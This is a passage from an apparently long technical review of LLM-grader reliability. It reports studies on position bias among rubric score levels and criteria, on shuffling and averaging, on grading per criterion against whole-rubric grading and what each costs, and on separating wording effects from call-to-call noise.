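| Qwen3-32B | 0.303 → 0.369 | 0.394 → 0.431 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.289 → 0.347 | 0.395 → 0.414 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.375 → 0.393 | 0.410 → 0.408 |

The exception is Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, which lost 0.046 on HANNA. For this grader, the ascending order agreed with humans better than any of the other nine, so averaging mixed the best order with worse ones. Shuffling protects against a bad order, but it can also hurt when the original order is a good one, and the developer can't detect that case without human ratings.

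Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, found the same problem with a different change to the rubric. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, and converted the scores back afterwards. The average of one call in each direction agreed better with human ratings than a single ordinary call in 13 of 14 cases. But in tests of four graders on five benchmarks, this average never clearly beat both two ordinary calls and two reversed calls. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, for example, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary calls but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed calls, so most of the gain came from the reversed scale working better for that grader.

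This result doesn't contradict the gains from shuffling, because reversing the numbers is a harsher change than reordering the lines and uses two calls instead of ten. It does show why comparing shuffling with only one fixed order is incomplete. If ascending order works poorly for a certain grader, switching to a better fixed order might bring much of the same improvement.

### How many orders are enough

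Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from using ten balanced orders they could get with fewer. They set the temperature to zero and pooled the results for HANNA and SummEval.

| Procedure | Calls per text | Share of the gain in human correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, once | 1 | 0% |
| Fixed order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
| Three orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten orders | 10 | 100% |

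Three different orders achieved far more than ten repeats, with less than a third as many calls. The formula for averaging over K versions of a prompt predicts almost the same curve. Averaging over K orders removes 1 − 1/K of the order variance, which is 67% for three orders, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Three orders should therefore achieve 74% of the reduction that ten achieve, and five should achieve 89%. Two orders should achieve about 56%, so the second call reduces the variance far more than any later call.

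The 8% for repeats applies only to graders that return nearly the same score every time at temperature zero. The scores of closed models served over the internet often vary more. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4.1-mini reached a correlation of 0.384 on HANNA with one call in the ascending order, 0.415 with ten repeats and 0.446 with ten orders. Repeats alone brought half of the gain from ten orders on HANNA and about 60% on SummEval. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's scores for the same text and order still had a standard deviation of 0.28 points on HANNA, compared with 0.12 for Qwen3-8B.

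Part of the gain may also have little to do with position. Different whole-number scores can average to a fraction, which places a text between two levels, whereas ten identical scores average to the same whole number. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31 while its position bias stayed the same. They attribute the rise to these intermediate values. The other five graders showed no such rise. For a grader like Qwen3.5-9B, any source of variation between calls might bring some of the gain that shuffling brings at temperature zero.

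### Prompt changes in place of shuffling

Changing the prompt would take less compute than making extra calls. Xu and colleagues tried five prompt changes and used the standard deviation of the place term to measure how strongly each grader still preferred certain places.

| Change to the prompt | Strength of the place preference, ordinary prompt = 1 |
|---|---|
| Describe the levels in running prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
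| Tell the grader to ignore the order of the levels | 0.99 |
| Show the grader its own score from the ascending order and ask it to score again | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Add two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

Telling the grader to ignore the order had almost no effect. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the preference stronger, so the list layout isn't the cause. Only the worked reference points noticeably reduced the preference, perhaps because concrete examples leave fewer texts on the border between two levels. Even then, two thirds of the preference remained, and it was still significant in 11 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset.

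Reference points require no extra calls, but someone has to write them, and they can change the standard that the grader applies. Li and colleagues found that adding a model answer marked as a 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores. For most of their graders, this changed more scores than any reordering did, and it generally improved agreement with human ratings. A developer can reasonably both add reference points and shuffle the levels, as long as every call contains the same reference points.

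Lowering the temperature didn't help either, since the bias was about the same at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. More reasoning had an irregular effect. On HANNA, a statistic that measures how unevenly GPT-OSS-20B chose among the places fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. More effort also did not reliably improve agreement with human ratings.

The earlier version of the study proposed finding one good order and keeping it. The developer tries several orders on a sample of texts and records, for each score, how often the grader picks it in each position. The developer then chooses the order in which these shares are closest to 20%. In most cases, the chosen order ranked in the top half of the ten orders for agreement with human ratings. A randomly chosen order would do so half the time, so the evidence for this method is weak.

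### Why the best answer can change when correlations barely do

Graders are often used to pick the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt, once by the average score over ten balanced orders and once by the average over ten readings of the fixed order. The table shows how often the top candidate differed between the two rankings, with graders sorted by the strength of their place preference.

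| Grader | Place preference (log-odds) | MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | 29% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 24% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | 15% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 18% | 25% | 33% |

The changes range from 15% to 41% of prompts and average 27%. A stronger bias does not necessarily mean more changes. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest preference but the highest average change rate of the six graders. As with swapped answers, individual verdicts can change a lot even when the average lean is small. The MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench figures rest on 80 prompts each, so differences of a few points between graders on those benchmarks mean little.

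Shuffling the score levels can change which of two answers wins while hardly affecting a correlation over the whole dataset. Suppose two answers to one prompt average 4.2 and 4.1 in the fixed order, and 4.0 and 4.1 after shuffling. The second answer now wins because the first answer's score fell by 0.2, but a correlation that also covers texts scored 1 and 2 stays almost the same.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far a grader's overall correlation with reference scores can diverge from its ability to pick the best answer. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after differences between prompts were removed. Picking the answer it scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks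 would have achieved. A newer grader, GPT-5.2, did much better on a smaller sample, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.70 and 69% of the possible improvement.

Ties were a large part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Ties probably account for some of the changed winners in Xu and colleagues' experiment too, because ten nearly identical readings of a fixed order often leave two answers tied, while ten different orders usually separate them. Variation between identical calls may account for others. Kim and colleagues found that on SummEval, GPT-5.4 repeated its own score 86% of the time with an unchanged prompt and 82% of the time with the numbers reversed, so most of the disagreement between the two directions would have occurred without the reversal.

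The new winners may also be no better than the old ones. The modest gains in correlation suggest that the shuffled average is somewhat more trustworthy, but a developer who selects answers this way should check the selections against human choices. When a wrong pick would have serious consequences, scoring each answer under three to five orders is a sensible precaution. For four candidates, that means 12 to 20 calls instead of 4. Shuffling the levels also doesn't change other features of the prompt, such as the order of the criteria, which Xu and colleagues found also affects scores.

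In reinforcement learning, the effect of a grader's preference for certain positions depends on how the training method uses the scores. If the method compares several answers to the same prompt, a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out, and the model learns from the differences between their scores. With a fixed order, an answer that gains from the grader's preference gains every time, so the model can learn to produce more answers like it. With a new random order for each call, much of that advantage becomes noise, which slows learning but doesn't consistently push the model in one direction. This argument is inferred from how scores are used in training, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Landesberg trained a model to test it. Xu and colleagues also didn't test the latest closed models, so the size of the effect in the graders that leading developers now use is unknown.

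## Shuffling the criteria or grading each one alone

When one call asks for scores on several criteria, the grader reads the criteria as a list and writes the scores one after another, so a criterion's score may depend on its place in the list. Shuffling the score levels doesn't change the order of the criteria, but a developer can shuffle the criteria too and average over several orders. A simpler remedy is to grade each criterion in a separate call, which leaves no criterion order to average over.

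### How far a score moves with its place in the list

Xu and colleagues tested criterion order on the two datasets with several criteria per text, using the same six graders and the same kind of balanced rotations as for score levels. SummEval has four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), which gives 8 rotated orders. HANNA has six, including empathy and surprise, which gives 12. In the prompt, they briefly described each criterion, told the grader to evaluate the criteria in the order listed, and asked for whole-number scores from 1 to 5 without explanations.

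For each grader and criterion, the researchers compared the scores the same texts received when the criterion came first, second and so on. The differences were statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. The two exceptions were one HANNA criterion for GPT-OSS-120B and one for Gemma-3-12B. The largest effect was on SummEval, where Qwen3.5-9B's average score on one criterion differed by 0.80 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions. On HANNA, Qwen3.5-9B scored engagement 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

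Most gaps were smaller. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across datasets. These figures compare the two extremes, so moving a criterion between two random positions would usually change its score by less.

A grader that is nearly unaffected by the order of score levels can still be sensitive to the order of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B was the least affected by where a score level appeared in the list, but its average gaps for criterion order were 0.25 and 0.30 points. Qwen3.5-9B was the second least affected by the position of score levels, but had the largest gaps for criterion order. A developer therefore has to test the two orders separately.

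### What averaging over criterion orders gains

Xu and colleagues again compared balanced orders, random orders, and one fixed order repeated, giving each procedure the same number of calls. Each story got 12 calls and each summary got 8. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst place, followed by the correlation with human ratings for the fixed order and for the balanced orders. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero.

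| Grader | HANNA: gap | HANNA: correlation | SummEval: gap | SummEval: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.201 → 0.290* | 0.23 | 0.399 → 0.433* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.300 → 0.323 | 0.30 | 0.400 → 0.421* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.244 → 0.263 | 0.53 | 0.423 → 0.444 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.330 → 0.337 | 0.39 | 0.445 → 0.451 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.338 → 0.381* | 0.21 | 0.455 → 0.486* |
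| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.347 → 0.354 | 0.43 | 0.483 → 0.507* |

The balanced orders did better in all 12 combinations of grader and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.090, but the advantage was statistically clear in only six. Random orders came within 0.02 of balanced ones every time, so reshuffling the criteria for each call is good enough.

The graders with the largest gaps did not gain the most. Qwen3.5-9B had the widest gaps on both datasets and no clear gain on either, while GPT-OSS-20B had fairly small gaps and the largest gain. A likely reason is that much of the gap is a uniform shift, such as half a point more for every story, which doesn't affect a correlation.

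Xu and colleagues did not report how much of the gain would remain with fewer criterion orders. The formula for averaging over K versions predicts that three orders would give about three quarters of the gain, as with score levels.

### Why the order might matter

One explanation is that earlier scores influence later ones. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, including the scores it has just written. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) called this an anchoring effect, after the human tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier. They had GPT-4 score summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

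Such a high correlation suggests that the grader hardly distinguished the two criteria. But it could also come from what psychologists call a halo effect, where the grader forms one overall impression of the summary and bases every score on it. This could produce nearly identical scores in any order, so it doesn't by itself explain why the order matters.

In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues tested order more directly by moving coherence from first to fourth place among the criteria and measuring how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with those of experts. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. This fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones, though the decline is small and both models are now old.

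Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed that an irrelevant score in the prompt can influence a grader. They told eight graders that a text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a score for the earlier attempt. That score was a random number below 4 on a 0-to-5 scale. Seven of the graders scored the same texts 0.03 to 0.71 points lower on average than they did without this information.

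This evidence is indirect because the number was supposedly an earlier score for the same work, not a score on another criterion, and the added information also included the attempt number and the word "revision". In closer tests on a few combinations of model and task, whether this information was present mattered much more than the value of the score. If earlier scores worked as anchors in a list of criteria, we would expect their values to matter.

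Xu and colleagues did not test any cause. Their prompt asked for only numbers, in list order, so the grader wrote each score right after the previous ones and could easily have anchored on them. A criterion's position in the prompt might also affect its score, regardless of the scores before it. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the list fixed and changing only the order in which the grader writes its scores. Until someone runs such a test, anchoring is a plausible conjecture.

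### One call per criterion

Grading each criterion in a separate call removes the influence of criterion order, whatever its cause. The toolkit *Autorubric* does this by default, sending the grader a prompt with the task, the text and a single criterion. The grader returns a verdict with a short explanation, and it can also answer that it can't assess the criterion. With several graders, the toolkit sends every criterion to every grader and combines their verdicts, for example by majority. It then turns the verdicts into a score much as HealthBench does, subtracting points for any penalties.

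The stated reason for this design is to keep the grader from mixing up criteria and to reduce halo effects. Separate calls are also common when rubrics supply rewards for training, according to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A verdict can still depend on order, because a criterion with several score levels has to list them in some order. Halo effects may also remain, since the grader reads the whole text in every call and may form the same overall impression each time.

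Some evidence suggests that grading each criterion in a separate call improves accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts on whether answers follow instructions, found that judging one criterion at a time works better than judging the whole checklist at once. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites another study of essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with humans. Two larger comparisons from 2026 give detailed numbers, but their results differ sharply.

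### Long transcripts and short texts

Peng and colleagues compared grading one criterion per call with grading two to five per call. They tested six graders on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and on transcripts of AI agents working on code, which averaged 49,400 tokens and included tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria marked as met and the share of unmet criteria marked as unmet, so random guessing gives 50%.

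On research reports, the effect of grouping two to four criteria ranged from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts, all six graders lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. The table shows the change from single-criterion calls for four of those graders.

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
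| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

These losses are large. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set of coding transcripts with single-criterion calls, so losing 31 points would leave it close to guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that a grader has trouble making several decisions when the evidence for each is scattered across a long transcript. They also replaced any reply that their software couldn't read with a random verdict, which may explain part of the loss, because a long reply covering several criteria has more places where an error could make it unreadable.

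The numbers are also noisy. This experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, so it would include only about 29 unmet coding criteria if the proportions stayed the same. Because the score averages over four categories, one changed verdict on an unmet criterion can move it by nearly two points. This noise may be why Kimi K2.6 seems to do better with five criteria than with four, but it can't explain losses of 20 or 30 points across several graders.

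The same study tested repeated votes on single-criterion calls. On coding transcripts, a majority of three improved balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points over a single vote. Going from three votes to nine added at most 1.7 points, and left GPT-OSS-120B 3.6 points below its single-vote result. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of GPT-OSS-120B's nine verdicts were wrong. Its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. On research reports, no grader gained more than 1.2 points from voting. For long transcripts, a developer with a limited number of calls should therefore use them to grade each criterion separately before repeating any verdict.

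*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found no such advantage for separate calls. The researchers, who also built Autorubric, compared its default of one criterion per call with calls that contained the whole rubric. Three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded 1,021 texts from nine datasets. Each text had about five criteria, so separate grading took 5,003 calls instead of 1,021.

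Accuracy differed clearly between whole-rubric and separate calls in only 4 of the 27 combinations of grader and dataset. Whole-rubric calls were more accurate on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by language learners, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. Separate calls were more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the essays, no grader's overall difference exceeded 1.2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

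The gain on essays may come more from Luna grading less harshly than from it understanding the criteria better. Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters when it graded each criterion separately, but only 1.05 levels below when it was given the whole rubric, so more of its scores matched theirs. On the cohesion criterion, however, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% with the whole rubric.

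Text length probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. In Rao and Callison-Burch's seven datasets with graded scales, no essay, dialogue or reply was longer than 1,114 words. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects on reports of about 7,000 tokens, and large losses only on transcripts seven times as long. The graders and criteria also differed, so it is unclear at what length grading the criteria together becomes harmful. Separate calls are the safer default for agent transcripts. For a page of text, the developer can choose mainly by price.

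Although whole-rubric and separate calls were similarly accurate, their verdicts differed on 24.3% of the criteria for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. When the researchers repeated the whole-rubric calls unchanged on a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed. Variation between identical calls therefore accounts for much of the difference, but not all. The two main sets of runs were eight days apart, so model updates may also have contributed.

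Averaging over shuffled lists brings a verdict closer to the grader's average over all orderings, which may differ from the verdict it gives when it sees the criterion alone. Rao and Callison-Burch judged each text once with the whole rubric, apart from the repeated tenth, so their results don't show how an average over several shuffled lists would compare with grading each criterion in a separate call.

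### Ten criteria: 3, 10 or 30 calls

For a rubric of ten criteria, grading the whole list three times, shuffled each time, takes 3 calls. Grading each criterion alone takes 10 calls, or 30 under three wordings. The number of calls is a poor guide to price, because providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. For example, the 3 calls on the full list produce 30 verdicts, while the 10 separate calls produce only 10.

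Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens, each criterion takes 50, and each verdict with its reasoning takes 200, and that an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The table shows the cost per text in multiples of the price of one input token.

| Procedure | Calls | Verdicts | Cost, 500-token text | Cost, 50,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, once | 1 | 10 | 11,500 | 61,000 |
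| Shuffled list, three times | 3 | 30 | 34,500 | 183,000 |
| Each criterion alone | 10 | 10 | 20,500 | 515,500 |
| Each alone, three wordings | 30 | 30 | 61,500 | 1,546,500 |

For the short text, ten separate calls cost less than three readings of the list because they produce a third of the output. For the long one, they cost almost three times as much because the grader reads 50,000 tokens ten times instead of three. With these numbers, the two procedures cost the same for a text of 2,500 tokens, and separate calls cost more for anything longer. If the grader returns only scores, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, there is so little output that the cost depends mainly on input even for short texts.

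Actual bills show the same pattern for short texts. Across all nine datasets, grading each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. On one dataset of dialogues with ten criteria per text, it took ten times as many calls but cost 2.47 times as much for Gemini and 2.06 times for DeepSeek, so it was cheaper than grading with the whole list three times would have been. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute most of the gap between calls and cost to output, since the graders reason about every criterion either way. Whole-rubric calls used only 29% to 34% fewer output tokens.

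The order of the prompt also affects the price because providers may discount input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. In these runs, the criterion came before the text, so Luna's discount covered little more than the shared instructions.

A failed request also loses fewer verdicts when each criterion is graded in a separate call. DeepSeek gave no usable reply to nine of the separate requests, which lost nine verdicts, while five failed whole-rubric requests lost 24.

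### What separate grading may lose

A grader given all the criteria together could in principle keep its verdicts consistent. If one criterion is that an answer gives the correct dose of a drug and another is that its dosing advice is safe, the first verdict is relevant to the second. Stureborg and colleagues mention that scoring one attribute may help with scoring another, but their results suggested the opposite. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

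It is reasonable to worry that separate grading makes a language model contradict itself more often, but neither source offers direct evidence of this. Rao and Callison-Burch's essay results show that grading the whole rubric in one call can be more accurate, but they measured agreement with human labels, not contradictions between related criteria. A developer whose criteria overlap can check for the problem without human labels by counting how often separate verdicts on related criteria conflict.

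## Telling the effect of wording from chance variation between calls

The two imaginary graders described earlier each pick answer A half of the time. The random grader decides by chance on every call, while the fixed grader's verdict depends only on the wording. A developer who tries two wordings, with one call each, gets conflicting verdicts half of the time from either grader.

Repeating one wording is as useful as trying new ones with the random grader, but only new wordings help with the fixed grader. Real graders fall somewhere in between, so a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement between two wordings would also occur between repeated calls with the same wording.

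### How often repeated calls disagree

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. A question's flip rate is the share of calls that did not return its most common verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.6% over both graders, but the median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and more than a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20%.

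Yagubyan takes the average flip rate to mean that about one in seven comparisons would change in a second run. The chance of a change is higher, because either run can return the less common verdict. On a question with a flip rate of 13.6% and no ties, two calls differ with probability 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or about 23.5%. The flip rate includes some position bias as well as call noise, because the order of the answers varied at random between calls. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

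Repeating a call shows which verdict a prompt usually produces. On average, the majority verdict of 11 calls had a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50. But another prompt may usually produce a different verdict. When Yagubyan tried a second template on ten of the questions, with 20 calls per template, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Wording may not explain all five changes, because the second template also added step-by-step instructions. And if a grader is almost evenly split on a question, two batches of 20 calls can have different majorities even with the same template.

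### What rewording changes beyond a repeat

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) directly compared rewording a prompt with repeating it. Its benchmark has 880 human-labeled items across four tasks: checking whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. The study tested 25 graders from eight companies. Each item came with two of five short templates for its task, such as one asking whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate".

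The researchers showed the grader each template twice. They measured how often it gave the same verdict when a template was repeated, then subtracted how often it gave the same verdict under both templates. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time with an unchanged template but only 79.2% with a reworded one, a loss in agreement of 0.206. The table shows the average loss for each task.

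| Task | Verdict | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Factual accuracy | yes/no | 0.057 |
| Better response | A or B | 0.045 |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.057 means that rewording the prompt produces about 6 more disagreements per 100 items than repeating it would. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a loss below 0.02 too small to matter in practice, although they chose this threshold after seeing the first results. Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so they allowed for similar errors among those models. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were then clearly above the threshold.

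The loss for coherence is so large mainly because the scale has five levels. Merging the ratings into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, reduced the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. Most changes moved the rating by one point, so rewording is less of a problem for a developer who averages scores than the share of changed ratings suggests. It is more of a problem for someone who requires a rating of at least 4, because a one-point change can decide whether a text passes.

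These results assume that the question is the same in both templates. Automatic checks confirmed that both required the same set of verdicts and that neither reversed the meaning of yes and no, but no independent person or model compared what the instructions meant. None of the 25 graders was an OpenAI model.

Graders that often contradicted themselves tended to show smaller losses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that lets a model work as an agent, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its agreement across wordings fell less, from 79.2% to 56.0%, so the loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. They argue that such noise hides sensitivity to wording, and they excluded combinations of grader and task with repeat agreement below 90% from their averages. Including them would have lowered the average loss for coherence to 0.158.

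### How a few repeats exaggerate the wording effect

Feng and colleagues, in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, collected over a million pairwise verdicts from six graders on three benchmarks. They combined every wording with both orders of the answers and repeated each combination several times. Their measure of total disagreement is the chance that two calls about the same pair of answers return different verdicts when each call uses a random wording and order. They split it into four parts:

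- Call noise is the chance that two calls with exactly the same prompt return different verdicts.
- The wording effect is how much the shares of the verdicts vary between wordings, after averaging over both orders.
- The order effect is how much these shares vary between the two orders, after averaging over wordings.
- The interaction is the remainder, which arises when some wordings strengthen the grader's position bias and others weaken it.

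The last three parts are average squared distances, so their values look small. If the grader can only answer A or B, a wording effect of 0.01 means a typical wording moves the probability of A by about 7 percentage points from its average, and an effect of 0.05 means about 16 points.

A developer never sees the true shares, only those in a handful of calls. If the random grader gets two calls per wording, it will return A twice under some wordings, B twice under others, and one of each under the rest. The wordings then appear to matter even though they have no effect. With K wordings and R calls for each combination of wording and order, treating the observed shares as the true ones inflates the wording effect on average by

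> (K − 1)/(2KR) × call noise

Each wording gets 2R calls over the two orders, so averaging them leaves 1/(2R) of the call noise in its shares. The factor (K − 1)/K appears because the distances are measured from the average of the same K wordings, which also contains some of that noise. The inflation shrinks with more repeats but not with more wordings.

The correction is to count agreement only between distinct calls. Squaring the observed shares is equivalent to checking every pair of calls for agreement, including each call paired with itself, which always agrees. With two calls per wording, half of the pairs are self-pairs, so the random grader would seem to agree with itself 75% of the time instead of the true 50%. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this inflation on average and requires only two calls per combination. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing agreement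 between wordings with agreement between two separate calls.

Feng and colleagues tested the correction by sending Qwen3.6-27B six identical prompts and treating them as different wordings, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. Corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance, and the researchers kept these values because replacing them with zero would raise the averages.

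Correcting for chance variation between calls can change which grader looks more sensitive to wording. In one comparison, the graders judged 50 pairs of answers under six versions of the prompt, with four calls per combination, so the measured effect of wording was inflated by 5/48 of the call noise.

| Grader | Call noise | Uncorrected wording effect | Inflation | Corrected wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
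| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.191 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Qwen seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma before the correction, but afterwards Gemma's wording effect was more than three times Qwen's. The evidence for this reversal is not conclusive, because the most cautious of the approximate intervals for the difference, −0.026 to 0.0005, just includes zero. The six versions differed only in the headings and markers around the instructions.

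A second comparison used 24 real rewordings, with two calls per combination. The table shows the wording effects before and after correction on 40 pairs from JudgeBench and 40 from LLMBar, which tests whether graders recognise the answer that follows instructions.

| Grader | LLMBar | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.072 → 0.007 | 0.097 → 0.012 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.027 → 0.014 |
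| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.034 → 0.009 | 0.059 → 0.012 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.034 → 0.009 | 0.045 → 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.027 → 0.008 | mostly unusable output |

Before correction for call noise, Qwen looked almost four times as sensitive as Gemma 4 on both benchmarks. After correction, Gemma 4's estimates were higher than Qwen's, and the estimates for all the graders were between 0.007 and 0.014. Most of the apparent differences between graders came from call noise, and the corrected values are too close together for a ranking of the graders to mean much.

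### Lower temperature, stronger wording effect

Lowering the temperature reduces chance variation between calls. Feng and colleagues tested whether it also changes the effect of wording. They ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B on 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings, both orders, and four calls per combination at each temperature.

| Part of the disagreement | Qwen, temp. 1 | Qwen, temp. 0.2 | Qwen, temp. 0 | Gemma, temp. 1 | Gemma, temp. 0 |
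|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call noise | 0.354 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Wording effect | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Order effect | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.430 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.139 | 0.126 |

At temperature 0, Qwen's call noise almost disappeared, but its wording effect was nearly five times as large as at temperature 1 (95% interval 3.3 to 8.5 times). Its order effect more than tripled. Gemma had little call noise even at temperature 1, and its wording effect rose by about three quarters at temperature 0.

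The increase appeared again in further tests. Repeating the test with fresh calls gave a ratio of 5.5 for Qwen. On three sets of new answer pairs, the wording effect rose by 0.026 to 0.042 for Qwen and by 0.007 to 0.011 for Gemma. The effect also rose in a group of 12 prompts that contained the same five sentences in different orders, so differences in vocabulary can't fully explain the increase.

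Simpler measurements would have missed the change. Qwen's uncorrected wording effect was 0.055 at both temperatures because, as the temperature fell, the inflation from chance variation shrank by as much as the real effect grew. Comparing single calls under different wordings would have been even more misleading. Their agreement rose from 57% to 71% as the temperature fell, so a developer could easily conclude that Qwen had become less sensitive to wording.

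### Two wordings that favour opposite answers

A model with two wordings shows how lower temperature can turn call noise into a wording effect. Suppose the log-odds of picking A are 0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under the other, and position has no effect. Temperature divides log-odds, so at temperature 0.2 they become 2.5 and −2.5. Let p be the probability of A under the wording that favours it. By symmetry, the probability under the other wording is 1 − p, and the average is one half. Then

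> call noise = 2p(1 − p)
>
> wording effect = 2(p − ½)²

The two always add up to one half, so whatever call noise loses, the wording effect gains.

| Temperature | Chance of A, first wording | Chance of A, second wording | Call noise | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.470 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 0.140 | 0.360 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.500 |

The grader's underlying preferences are the same in every row. At a very high temperature it would behave like the random grader, and at temperature 0 it behaves like the fixed one. If the grader writes only a verdict, temperature 0 gives the same result as a majority vote over endless repeats at temperature 1. Both return the more probable verdict without showing how weak the preference was.

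The outcome differs when both wordings favour the same answer. With log-odds of 0.5 and 1.5, the probabilities of A are 62% and 82% at temperature 1, which gives a wording effect of 0.019. At temperature 0 both probabilities become 100%, and the wording effect disappears along with the call noise. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of item. Across 240 answer pairs, lowering the temperature increased Qwen's wording effect on 177 and reduced it on 55. For Gemma, it increased the effect on 64 and reduced it on 12. The pairs on which wordings agree help explain why Qwen's total disagreement fell instead of staying constant as it does in the model.

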